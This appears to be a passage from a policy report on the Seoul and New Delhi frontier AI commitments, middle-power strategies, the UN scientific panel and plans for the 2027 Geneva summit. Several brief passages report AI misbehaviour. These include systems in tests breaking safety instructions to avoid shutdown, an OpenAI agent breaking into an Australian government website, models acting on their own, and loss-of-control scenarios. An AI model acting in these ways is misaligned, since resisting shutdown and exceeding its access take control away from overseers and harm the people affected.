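The two matches in the table are loose. Under clause V, companies promised to get better at finding severe risks, whereas the New Delhi tests are meant to make models work well for people who do not speak English. Clause VII covers safety measures, while the New Delhi data cover jobs, skills and productivity. The Indian government mentioned risk when it explained the usage pledge, but according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, it meant the risks of "technological change" in general.

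The language pledge might slightly reduce catastrophic risks if companies also tested their safeguards in languages such as Hindi or Khmer, but the published descriptions include no commitment to do so.

### Who signed, and who stayed out

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). With Zhipu, one of the original 16, three of the 20 companies were Chinese.

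The Asia Group names 11 companies behind the Delhi commitments. Seven had also made the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere from its shorter list.

Thirteen companies from the Seoul list are missing from the Asia Group's list, including xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Samsung, Naver and all three Chinese developers. The Asia Group introduces its names with "including", so the list may be incomplete. No company seems to have refused publicly, and it is not known whether India asked them all. The absence of the Chinese companies is still a loss, because all three had promised much more within the previous two years.

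### Did companies keep their promises?

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they would handle severe risks. A month after that deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had done so. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, and they made up 60% of all signatories.

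| Framework published by March 2025 | No framework counted by then |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

A year later, after the New Delhi summit, IAPS still found that several frameworks were missing and that companies varied in how well they followed the clauses on transparency and outside evaluation. It is unclear how many of the eight caught up later in 2026.

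Publishing a framework is also easier than meeting the Seoul text's requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the frameworks of five leading developers, it described Anthropic's limit on acceptable risk as qualitative. A qualitative limit can be sensible, but it leaves a company more room than a numerical one would to decide that a worrying test result is within the limit.

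The leading companies have at least kept their documents up to date. Four of the five that the institute compared were revised versions from 2025. The fifth company, xAI, issued a new framework in December 2025 and another in June 2026. The first covers two main kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and xAI (2025) states that it complies with California's law on frontier AI. In the second, xAI (2026) refers to the European Union's code of practice. Developers now have legal reasons to write the frameworks they promised voluntarily in Seoul, so a framework from 2026 is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments still have any force.

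It is too early to find anyone in breach of the Delhi commitments, because companies have until the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027, to publish their usage data. They are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which began a year before the New Delhi summit to support a G7 code of conduct. The OECD's next review will draw on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

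The language pledge has no published deadline or minimum standard, so almost any new test would satisfy it. Anthropic made a start during the summit by announcing tests with three Indian organisations, according to The Asia Group.

### Is a weak promise much of a loss?

One could argue that little was lost when companies made weaker promises if they had kept their stronger ones badly. Some evidence supports this view. Even before Seoul, four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but three had not yet given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). An unenforced promise can also do harm if it persuades governments that legislation is unnecessary.

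But the 60% rate understates what the Seoul commitments achieved. The companies that published frameworks include the American developers with the most capable models, while most of the eight others had much less capable ones. METR's first comparison, in 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR could list nine more companies. Some of them might have written frameworks anyway because European rules were on the way, but the public deadline, which many of them met, probably explains at least part of the increase.

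Strong promises are useful even when companies break them, because outsiders can notice the breach. METR and IAPS could identify the companies that had fallen short only because the companies had promised a particular document by a particular date. If one of the companies releases a model next year that helps somebody build a weapon, critics can hold it to clause IV of the Seoul commitments, but the company could still be meeting its Delhi commitments.

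There is also no evidence yet that modest promises are better kept. Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments in New Delhi were a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. They could, but a pledge on usage data is an odd first step towards a treaty on dangerous models, and the Seoul commitments were already a better one.

The Delhi commitments did not replace the Seoul ones, which have no expiry date and still apply to the seven companies that made both. But the companies did not face a review in New Delhi. The Indian hosts could have asked all 20 to show their thresholds, explain any changes and say whether a model had come close to crossing one, without any new promises or an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The French hosts could have done the same in Paris. Instead, the Paris statement only "notes" the Seoul commitments, and the New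 Delhi Declaration does not mention them.

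## How safety groups worked around the India summit, and what middle powers can do

The official programme in New Delhi gave little space to catastrophic risk, so a few non-profits and university researchers held their own meetings before and during the summit. They persuaded ministers, company staff and the summit's organisers to attend. Many speakers argued that middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China, could push the leading AI developers to be more careful by acting together. Hardly any official decision can be traced to these meetings, and the case for a coalition is much stronger on why middle powers should care than on how they would change the developers' behaviour.

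### Reaching the organisers early

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, started months before the summit. By early October 2025 it had held a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's IT ministry made the dialogue an official pre-summit event.

The guests worth persuading included Abhishek Singh, who ran the summit; Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired its safety group; Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser; and Amit Shukla, who handles cyber diplomacy at the foreign ministry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Britain's AI safety institute also sent people. One of the three panels dealt with international governance and safety, while safety had only one of the summit's seven working groups. Two of the Oxford researchers then held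 separate meetings with Singh, Sood and Shukla.

The organisers expected their findings to feed into the summit's results. The think tank had the same hope for the 22 events it held between August 2025 and January 2026, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). These groups had good access early enough to influence the summit, but the declaration that governments endorsed in February does not contain the word "safety". The Oxford group names no funder and has not published its requests to Indian officials, so it is hard to tell whether it failed to persuade them or asked for something easier to grant.

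### Three events in three days

AI Safety Connect, which Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes co-founded, holds meetings at each summit and at the UN General Assembly. It ran events on three consecutive days in New Delhi.

About 250 people from governments, companies and research groups came to the first event, a full day at the Imperial Hotel on 18 February. Asianet Newsable reported speeches by Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister at the time, and Lucilla Sioli, who heads the EU's AI Office. Yoshua Bengio took part in a public conversation about where frontier AI was heading. AI Safety Connect said a workshop on defining and governing unacceptable risks drew on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI. Hodes complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these gatherings and said his group wanted "to put it back".

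The Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety work, paid for that day, according to AI Safety Connect's event page. Founders of three of these funders also spoke. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, called for regulation in the opening address. The other two were Eileen Donahoe, the founder of Sympatico and a former US envoy for digital freedom, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. This is common at conferences, but it means that some of the strongest calls for action came from people who had helped pay for the event.

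The second event was an evening for industry, held with the advisory firm DGA Group a few hours after the Indian government announced the Delhi commitments. Hodes welcomed the commitments but said they did not address how companies assess risks before deployment, according to Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026). One panel included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and CAISI, the American government's testing body, so the hotel event had an American official presence that the Singapore exchanges apparently lacked. The organisers finished by asking companies to bring something concrete, such as a pilot or a metric, to the next meeting.

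On 20 February the non-profit AI Safety Connect held a panel inside the summit's main venue. The speakers were Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo; her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo; Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD; Sangbu Kim of the World Bank; and Tallinn. The Indian government lists the session on its website, and Digital India describes it as a discussion of how developing economies could shape AI safety together rather than remain "rule-takers". It was among the summit's clearest public discussions of frontier risk.

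Cormann made the most specific proposal, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He wanted governments and developers to share information about AI failures and near misses in a common format that the OECD's partnership on AI was developing. This could grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories, and companies that reported in good faith would face no penalty. As a start, 25 organisations in nine countries had already published reports on how they manage risk under the G7's voluntary code. But those reports describe procedures, and companies will find it much harder to admit that something went wrong.

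### The scientific report and the Global South network

Earlier that day another panel discussed the second International AI Safety Report. The session's title, as given in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), refers to digital ministers, but Teo was the only one on the panel. She appeared with Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute.

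Bengio named AI agents as the most important change since 2025 because they may work for hours or days with their users' passwords and internet access. He and Nelson also thought a step was missing between the evidence and any laws that might follow from it. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would help a small country's government, which may accept the science but have nobody to work out how to respond. The discussion did not commit any government to act on the report.

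Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab is one of the founders, introduced the Global South research network the same day, already calling it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the other founders as Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. It is not publicly clear who funds the network. Staff from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation spoke at the launch, but that does not establish that either organisation is a funder.

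Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in incident reports;
- guidance for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- a study of AI tools that give health information.

These deal with faults that could kill people, though not with biological weapons or loss of control. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells a chatbot that her waters have broken. The local phrase literally means that she has thrown away water, and a model that took it that way would miss the emergency.

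Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, asked the network to add regional branches, a yearly red-teaming exercise and perhaps a Global South AI safety report. The red teaming could eventually cover more dangerous abilities, but he pointed out that researchers in poorer countries lack the computing power and model access that such work requires.

### Did any government decide anything?

The declaration's safety passage was final by 10 February, so AI Safety Connect's events eight to ten days later could not have changed it. Only the earlier dialogues could have influenced the passage, and the text shows no sign that they did.

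Singh promised the network that the IndiaAI Mission would provide "all necessary support", but did not name a sum. At the industry evening, Duddilla Sridhar Babu, the IT minister of the Indian state of Telangana, announced that his state would be a "regulatory co-builder" alongside groups like AI Safety Connect. It is unclear what that means, and no law or budget appears to have followed.

The panel where Cormann argued for sharing near misses may have influenced Singapore, but it was at most one influence among several. Teo was on the panel, and eight months later her prime minister proposed an incident-reporting pilot that would include near misses. But Singapore already co-chaired the OECD partnership that was developing the common format, and the Singapore Consensus had called for incident reporting in 2025. Meetings like these can also have slower effects, such as when an official later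 calls someone she met at one, but outsiders can't check that.

### The case for a coalition

Speakers at the side events repeatedly discussed what countries outside the United States and China could do. Schoof said these countries were "not powerless spectators" and made up most of the world economy. Miailhe's group listed coalition diplomacy, government purchasing and standard-setting as ways to influence the race, according to CIOL (2026). Their combined argument is that only the United States and China build the leading models, but every other country would share the harm if those models went badly wrong. These other countries control things that developers need, including customers, market access, technical standards and parts of the supply chain, and could make developers behave more safely if they used this leverage together.

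The claim about who builds the models is basically right. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute, a think tank, put their share of "notable" models at 87% in DQ Channels' *AI Safety Connect debates on risks, digital divide and industry implications*. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American.

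This concentration is also the best argument against the coalition. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says the concentration leaves no "forcing function" for a global conversation, because the countries that build frontier AI don't need most others to take part. A middle power can reply that it has something those countries need, but it has to show what that is.

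Shared harm is harder to dispute. An engineered disease would cross borders, and a hacker can attack a hospital from another continent. Middle powers may even be more vulnerable than the countries that build the models. *Sovereign by necessity* describes how a state could lose access to the best models for defending its networks while attackers kept using others that were nearly as good. In June 2026, when the American government restricted Anthropic's strongest models, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too.

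But a state can be exposed to a risk without making it a priority. Transformer reported before the summit that catastrophic risk was low on the agenda of most developing countries, which worried more about getting access to AI at all. Even at AI Safety Connect's event, Amitabh Kant, formerly India's chief G20 negotiator, spoke mainly about whether women, farmers and students would be able to use the technology. A coalition that included India would have to bargain over access as well as safety.

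### How much leverage there is

The new Global South network plans to work on government purchasing. A ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer supplied the results of independent tests. At the network's launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said there was "no penalty of not being safe", and losing a contract would create one. To address catastrophic risk, though, the required tests would have to cover the whole model. A health ministry that tests only its own chatbot will learn whether it gives good advice in Chichewa, but not whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen. Most governments are also small customers, so they would have to agree on the same terms before a large developer took much notice.

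Middle powers probably have less leverage from access to their markets than their user numbers suggest. Dwan said that 40% of ChatGPT's users were in middle-income countries, but a large share of users is not necessarily a large share of revenue, and a government that blocked a popular service would first annoy its own citizens. The threat became weaker still in June 2026, when Washington restored access for trusted partners before others, which gave governments that want to be trusted partners a reason to avoid disputes. The European Union has more leverage because its market is large and rich and it can impose fines. Sioli said in New Delhi that 27 companies had signed up to its voluntary codes.

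Teo made the best case for standards with an example from aviation. When an A380, the largest passenger jet, takes off, the next aircraft has to wait for the disturbed air to clear. Singapore builds no airliners, but it still has to know how long the wait should be, which takes research, simulation and tests in tropical storms. Airlines would also find it awkward if every country set a different wait. A small state with good evidence can therefore help write a rule that others adopt. AI standards would be harder to enforce, because an aircraft landing in Singapore has to obey local controllers, whereas Singaporeans can use a model running in a Texas data centre.

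### Korea's memory chips

South Korea seems to have the strongest lever. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed them data very quickly. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, control roughly 90% of the supply, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee. Fierce Network's *How South Korea became the memory backbone of the global AI infrastructure* quotes a credit-rating agency's estimate of 80–90% for Korean firms.

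If Seoul banned the use of Korean memory to train very large models without independent safety tests, it would have to get companies such as Nvidia to police their customers, or else stop memory sales to them altogether. AI developers mostly don't buy the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix sell it to these companies, which build it into processors that end up in data centres around the world.

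A halt would hurt because Micron, an American company that also makes this memory, could not quickly replace most of the world's supply. New factories take years to build. But processors already in data centres would keep working, so developers could keep running their current models and training new ones in the meantime.

Korea would suffer sooner than they did. Semiconductors made up 43.8% of its exports in June 2026, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help* (2026), so a 10% fall in chip exports would by itself cut total exports by more than 4%. Washington could also retaliate, since Korean chip factories use American equipment and Korea relies on American troops for its defence. The United States has already used Korea's leverage over memory chips for its own purposes, by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory to China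 in December 2024, including memory made in Korea.

A threat this large is hard to believe when Seoul wants only a safety test in return. It seems more realistic for Korea to make a modest request, asking that its safety institute see new models before release as part of a wider deal on reliable supplies. Korea's 2026 agreements with American developers include no such promise, though there is no sign that it raised memory chips in those talks.

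The Netherlands is another test of supply leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Bennett School (2026) describes them as a potential "weapon" for cutting a country off. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior officials from the US and Dutch governments about their export-control negotiations and found that ASML gives little leverage on its own. If that is true of a company with no real competitor, Korea should not expect much leverage from memory chips alone.

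Korea, the Netherlands and others could in principle combine their leverage, which would make it harder for the United States to punish any one of them, but each would be tempted to let the others take the risk. They might also prefer to use that leverage for something other than safety. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers should gain enough bargaining power to avoid becoming subordinate to the two leaders, and that their best opening is in robotics and industrial AI. Those are sensible aims, but a government that can win a concession from Washington will probably ask for chips and models before it asks for loss-of-control testing.

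### Could a coalition change what developers do?

Nobody seems to have announced a coalition on catastrophic risk at the New Delhi summit, though summits can create coalitions with named members. The Paris summit launched one on AI's environmental effects with 91 partners, including 11 governments, among them India and South Korea, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026).

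The members would also need to want the same thing. At the end of the ministers' panel, Donahoe asked each speaker what to prioritise over the next year or two. Teo wanted updated research priorities and better testing tools, Gobind wanted permanent institutions, and Kim wanted more money for building safety in from the start. Tallinn wanted AI companies to slow down. Cormann declined to pick one measure and said that governments had to catch up in every area. The answers were reasonable, but no developer could have worked out from them what these countries would require of it.

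Tallinn had the most ambitious idea of what a coalition could achieve. The Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He said it had more than 130,000 signatures. He thinks the enormous cost of the leading projects makes them easier to stop, because nobody can raise and spend such sums on something illegal. He is probably right, but a law in Malaysia or the Netherlands would not make a project illegal in California. Middle powers would have to persuade Washington and Beijing, or cut off supplies, which would raise the same difficulties as with Korea's chips.

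Leicht thinks even the more modest versions will fail. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises his view that using these countries' domestic rules to constrain frontier developers was always marginal and is now counterproductive. Europe is a partial counterexample, since large developers have signed its code and xAI's safety framework refers to it. This shows that a big enough market can change what developers write down. There is much less evidence that Europe has changed which models they build or when they release them, and no other middle power has a market of that size.

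### A small forum beside a large one

Lucia Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set out a two-track design in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a month before the Paris summit. A small core group would handle the safety of advanced AI, while a wider group would handle the public uses of AI. The memo had 30 authors, including Bengio, Miailhe and several researchers at Chinese institutions, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

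States could qualify for the core track through their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of experts or their regulations, and the main AI companies could attend as observers. The memo also proposed a small permanent staff, technical meetings between summits, and a steering group of the past, present and next hosts. The reasoning is that a small group can reach firm agreements, while the United Nations already gives every state a place to speak.

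The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union for the core track. The list includes Singapore, South Korea, India, the United States and China, but no country from Africa or Latin America. It omits Brazil, which later co-chaired the New Delhi summit's safety group, and Kenya, which belongs to the international network of safety institutes. The memo recommends rotating the summit between regions, but core members would choose the hosts from among themselves, so with this membership the summit could never go to Africa or Latin America.

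The memo acknowledged that a small group might look exclusive or biased, and that separating advanced AI from the rest might be artificial, but still argued that the subject needed its own forum. After New Delhi, an update to the memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), renewed the proposal. It argued that wider public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI, and that the summits still relied on informal arrangements and on whatever agenda the host chose.

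The experience of Paris and New Delhi supports the case for a standing core track. With one in place, the Indian hosts could have had all seven of their working groups, and somebody would still have been responsible for following up the Seoul commitments. A fair version would admit at least one or two countries from each region and let the wider group put questions to the core.

### Why would a great power talk?

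Velasco doubts that a superpower would discuss national security with much weaker states, but the same doubt applies to her own core track. She told Transformer that it "wouldn't make sense" to talk to every country about a new model that had shown signs of rogue behaviour. But Italy, Spain and the Netherlands are on the suggested list, and Washington might not see why it should tell them about a dangerous model either.

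One reply, from *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), is that great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, which gives technically able middle powers such as South Korea and Singapore a chance to mediate and certify. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit some kind of AI training, each might accept a Singaporean inspector more readily than one from the other side. Singapore has already brought scientists from both countries together and can make a deal easier to check, but it can't make the two governments want one.

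Weaker states may also have information that the great powers need. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in 2026, some of the evidence was presumably on Australian servers. An agent that escapes its developer's control could turn up in any country with an internet connection, and the developer's home government would want to hear about it quickly. Countries can share that kind of information without revealing military secrets, so it is a more promising start than asking a superpower to describe its most dangerous model.

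An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that if something terrible happened in 2029, governments would be glad a summit series still existed. That is a fair, if modest, reason to keep all these countries meeting, although in an emergency governments would also need people who already had each other's contact details and had agreed what to report.

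## Which later forums took up catastrophic risks, and why

By the end of 2026, scientists advising the United Nations and experts working for a Chinese-led conference had written plainly about catastrophic AI risks. Governments said less about them. The co-chairs of a large UN meeting in July did not list these risks among the areas where countries were converging, and the Swiss hosts of the next summit have mostly talked about other things. Mentions of severe risks in later texts usually trace back to the International AI Safety Report or to the new models of 2026, and hardly ever to the documents from Singapore and New Delhi.

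### What the UN scientific panel found

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created the panel the next year. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel. Its members include Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the safety group in New Delhi.

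The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than ways of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and thought the risk of losing control would grow as people gave AI agents more freedom to act. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Although the panel's mandate excludes prescribing policy, it wanted rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting so that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm".

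The panel was more hesitant about biology. It accepted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but said it could not yet judge the size of that risk with confidence. This caution fits the evidence better than the Singapore Consensus, which warned the same month that a major attack could happen within months or years. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it could not have covered state weapons programmes.

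Severe risks take up a fairly small part of the document, which also covers jobs, elections, children, farming and languages that AI handles badly. Ressa and Bengio's panel had to write for every UN member government, most of which have more immediate worries than loss of control. The executive summary does include severe risks, so officials who read only the summary may still see them.

None of the report's 386 references is to the Singapore Consensus, and the report does not mention the Trusted AI Commons. The Commons had not opened, so there was little to cite. The omission of the Consensus is harder to explain, because although the 2026 edition came out too late for the panel to use, the 2025 edition had been available for more than a year. The panel's list of places where developers, governments and scientists already meet includes all four summits, a conference in Shanghai and the network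 of safety institutes, but not the Singapore exchange, which had brought together the same three groups.

By contrast, the panel relied repeatedly on Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It cited the report for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers who wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. The reused wording and the citation are clear evidence of a link back to Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the report.

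### What governments took from it

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the panel reported. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, lasted nearly three hours.

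The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement identified by the co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. These are that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, especially those of children, need protection; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks.

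Delegates may still have raised those subjects. A list of what governments agree on leaves out whatever they dispute, and the United States had opposed the Dialogue from the start. But the delegates had just received a scientific report whose summary warned of catastrophe, and the list did not include that warning.

Some people and ideas from New Delhi reached Geneva, but neither of the two examples here concerned catastrophic risk. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, quoted Urvashi Aneja, a founder of the Global South research network launched in New Delhi, on the lack of "oversight capacity" in poorer countries. Its account also mentions these countries' need for help with evaluations, purchasing standards and incident reporting, all among the network's first projects. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)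 describes another group, focused on who gets to take part in AI governance, that sent submissions to the Dialogue during and after the Indian summit and met in Geneva as soon as the Dialogue ended.

The governments' own link to the UN was weaker still. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it striking that the New Delhi Declaration mentioned neither the panel nor the Dialogue, although the UN had designed both to be its main venues for the subject. Kenya, Brazil and the other countries that had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons could have used the declaration to send the Commons to Geneva for adoption or funding, but did not.

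Extreme risks got more attention at side events than in the Dialogue itself. At one such event, speakers cited the treaty banning landmines as a model for how smaller states and campaigners can work together to contain these risks, according to FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also discussed the leverage that countries have as buyers of AI and suppliers of its components. Speakers had made much the same argument throughout the side events in New Delhi, but the idea is an old one in arms control, and the Geneva speakers may have reached it on their own.

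### Singapore's channel to the UN

Only Singapore tried to bring work from an Asian venue into the Dialogue. When Teo opened the second exchange on 18 May, seven weeks before the Geneva meeting, she said the UN Development Programme was working with the Singapore AI Safety Hub and IMDA to connect the discussions to that meeting.

The arrangement made sense because IMDA had organised the exchange, the Hub knew the researchers, and the UN agency has offices in most of the countries that had no scientist there. But Teo did not say what the three would send to Geneva or who would receive it, and the co-chairs' four points show no trace of the Singapore Consensus. The channel may have worked in ways not visible in such a short list, for instance by getting a speaker onto a panel. A published submission would settle whether it did work.

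Personal ties are easier to see. Bengio helped lead both the second Singapore exchange and the UN panel, but he was already chairing the International AI Safety Report before the first exchange and was an obvious choice for the UN. The General Assembly appointed him and Ravindran in February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit and three months before the second exchange, so neither meeting's results can have had much influence on the appointments.

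### China-led forums, BRICS and talks between the great powers

The clearest treatment of catastrophic risk in a China-led forum came from the World Internet Conference, which is separate from the better-known AI conference in Shanghai. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November 2026 assessment had five categories, including "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which it defined mainly by loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They considered crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing because these were already doing harm. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they still wanted developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut systems down, similar to what companies had promised in Seoul.

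The contributor lists give some evidence that contacts spread because the same people took part in more forums. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), the previous year's volume, lists nobody from AI Safety Connect. The 2026 list includes both of that group's founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had run the side events in New Delhi nine months earlier. It also adds Xue Lan, who helped to draft the first Singapore Consensus, and staff of Huawei and Ant Group, two of the Chinese companies that had joined the second exchange.

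They did not introduce the subject there, though. The 2025 volume already had a section on preventing major global risks from AI, and it described Chinese government documents that dealt with loss of control. The earliest of those documents dates from 2024, before the first Singapore exchange. The 2026 volume says it does not represent any country's position, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts may say in public than of what Beijing would negotiate.

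The 2025 volume calls for a UN-centred system and presents the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed at the 2025 Shanghai conference, as a Chinese contribution to global governance. The proposal has so far concerned leadership and membership. IAPS wrote in February 2026 that the next Shanghai conference would show whether China meant to push the proposal harder, and that China was presenting AI as a public good for developing countries. IAPS also saw India's BRICS summit as a chance to turn momentum from the New Delhi AI summit into cooperation among developing nations, but the priorities it would have inherited from New Delhi left out severe risks.

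These venues contributed even less to relations between Washington and Beijing. Before the Paris summit, the two governments had already talked about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that November that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Singapore nor New Delhi produced a standing channel between the two governments, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes them as moving further apart in mid-2026.

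Brookings describes a more promising discussion at the G7 summit that France hosted that summer. The commitments concerned children's safety, but leaders also discussed sharing information on AI incidents, and India and South Korea were among the invited partners. Incident sharing is one of the few practical ideas that recur across the Singapore Consensus, the New Delhi side events, the Chinese-led assessment and Singapore's October 2026 proposal.

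### Switzerland's plans for 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates at the UN Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He said Switzerland would stress participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries; closer ties between rule-making, science and practical use; and governance that works in practice.

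Rösti also listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. He was speaking partly for about 40 countries in a coalition on online freedom, so the summit's programme may not follow his list. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) gives the summit's focus as human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI. "Trustworthy" could cover frontier risks, but organisers in New Delhi tended to use the same word after they had dropped "safety".

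In August the government set the summit's broad direction (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plans with a budget of nearly six million francs (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Scientists from rival countries have long worked together at CERN, so her appointment at least suits the aim of linking rules to science.

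It is not yet clear how much attention the Geneva summit will give to severe risks, but the UN's schedule gives the Swiss hosts some easy opportunities to address them. The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the second UN Dialogue meets in New York in May. If the Swiss want to connect science with rule-making, they could ask governments to respond to what the panel says about loss of control.

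### Did the venues cause the revival, or did events?

Attention to severe risk rose in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted on their own. In the autumn, staff at leading laboratories issued public warnings.

One explanation is that the venues helped by maintaining a shared vocabulary and personal contacts through a bad year. When officials needed to discuss a dangerous model, they already had terms such as "loss of control" and "risk threshold", and knew whom to call. The other explanation is that a model able to break into the world's software would have got governments' attention regardless of what anyone had written in Singapore.

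The panel's account of Mythos makes the second explanation plausible. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With help from such models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The panel called this a 1,000% surge, and Mozilla's increase is probably the source of the similar figure that the Singapore Consensus gave without a reference. If so, the two documents are similar here because both describe the same event.

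By early May, Singapore's ministers were answering questions in parliament about Mythos and critical infrastructure. Two weeks later, Teo told the exchange that momentum had "begun to shift", that the work started a year before had proved unexpectedly timely, and that they were well placed to "ride this change". She described the shift as coming from outside the exchange, though few people had more reason to claim that the exchange had caused it.

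The dated decisions of 2026 fit a mixture of the two explanations.

| When | Decision or text | Known link to an Asian venue | Known link to the year's events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US order on voluntary model reviews before release | None | Came two months after Mythos and covers cyber risks |
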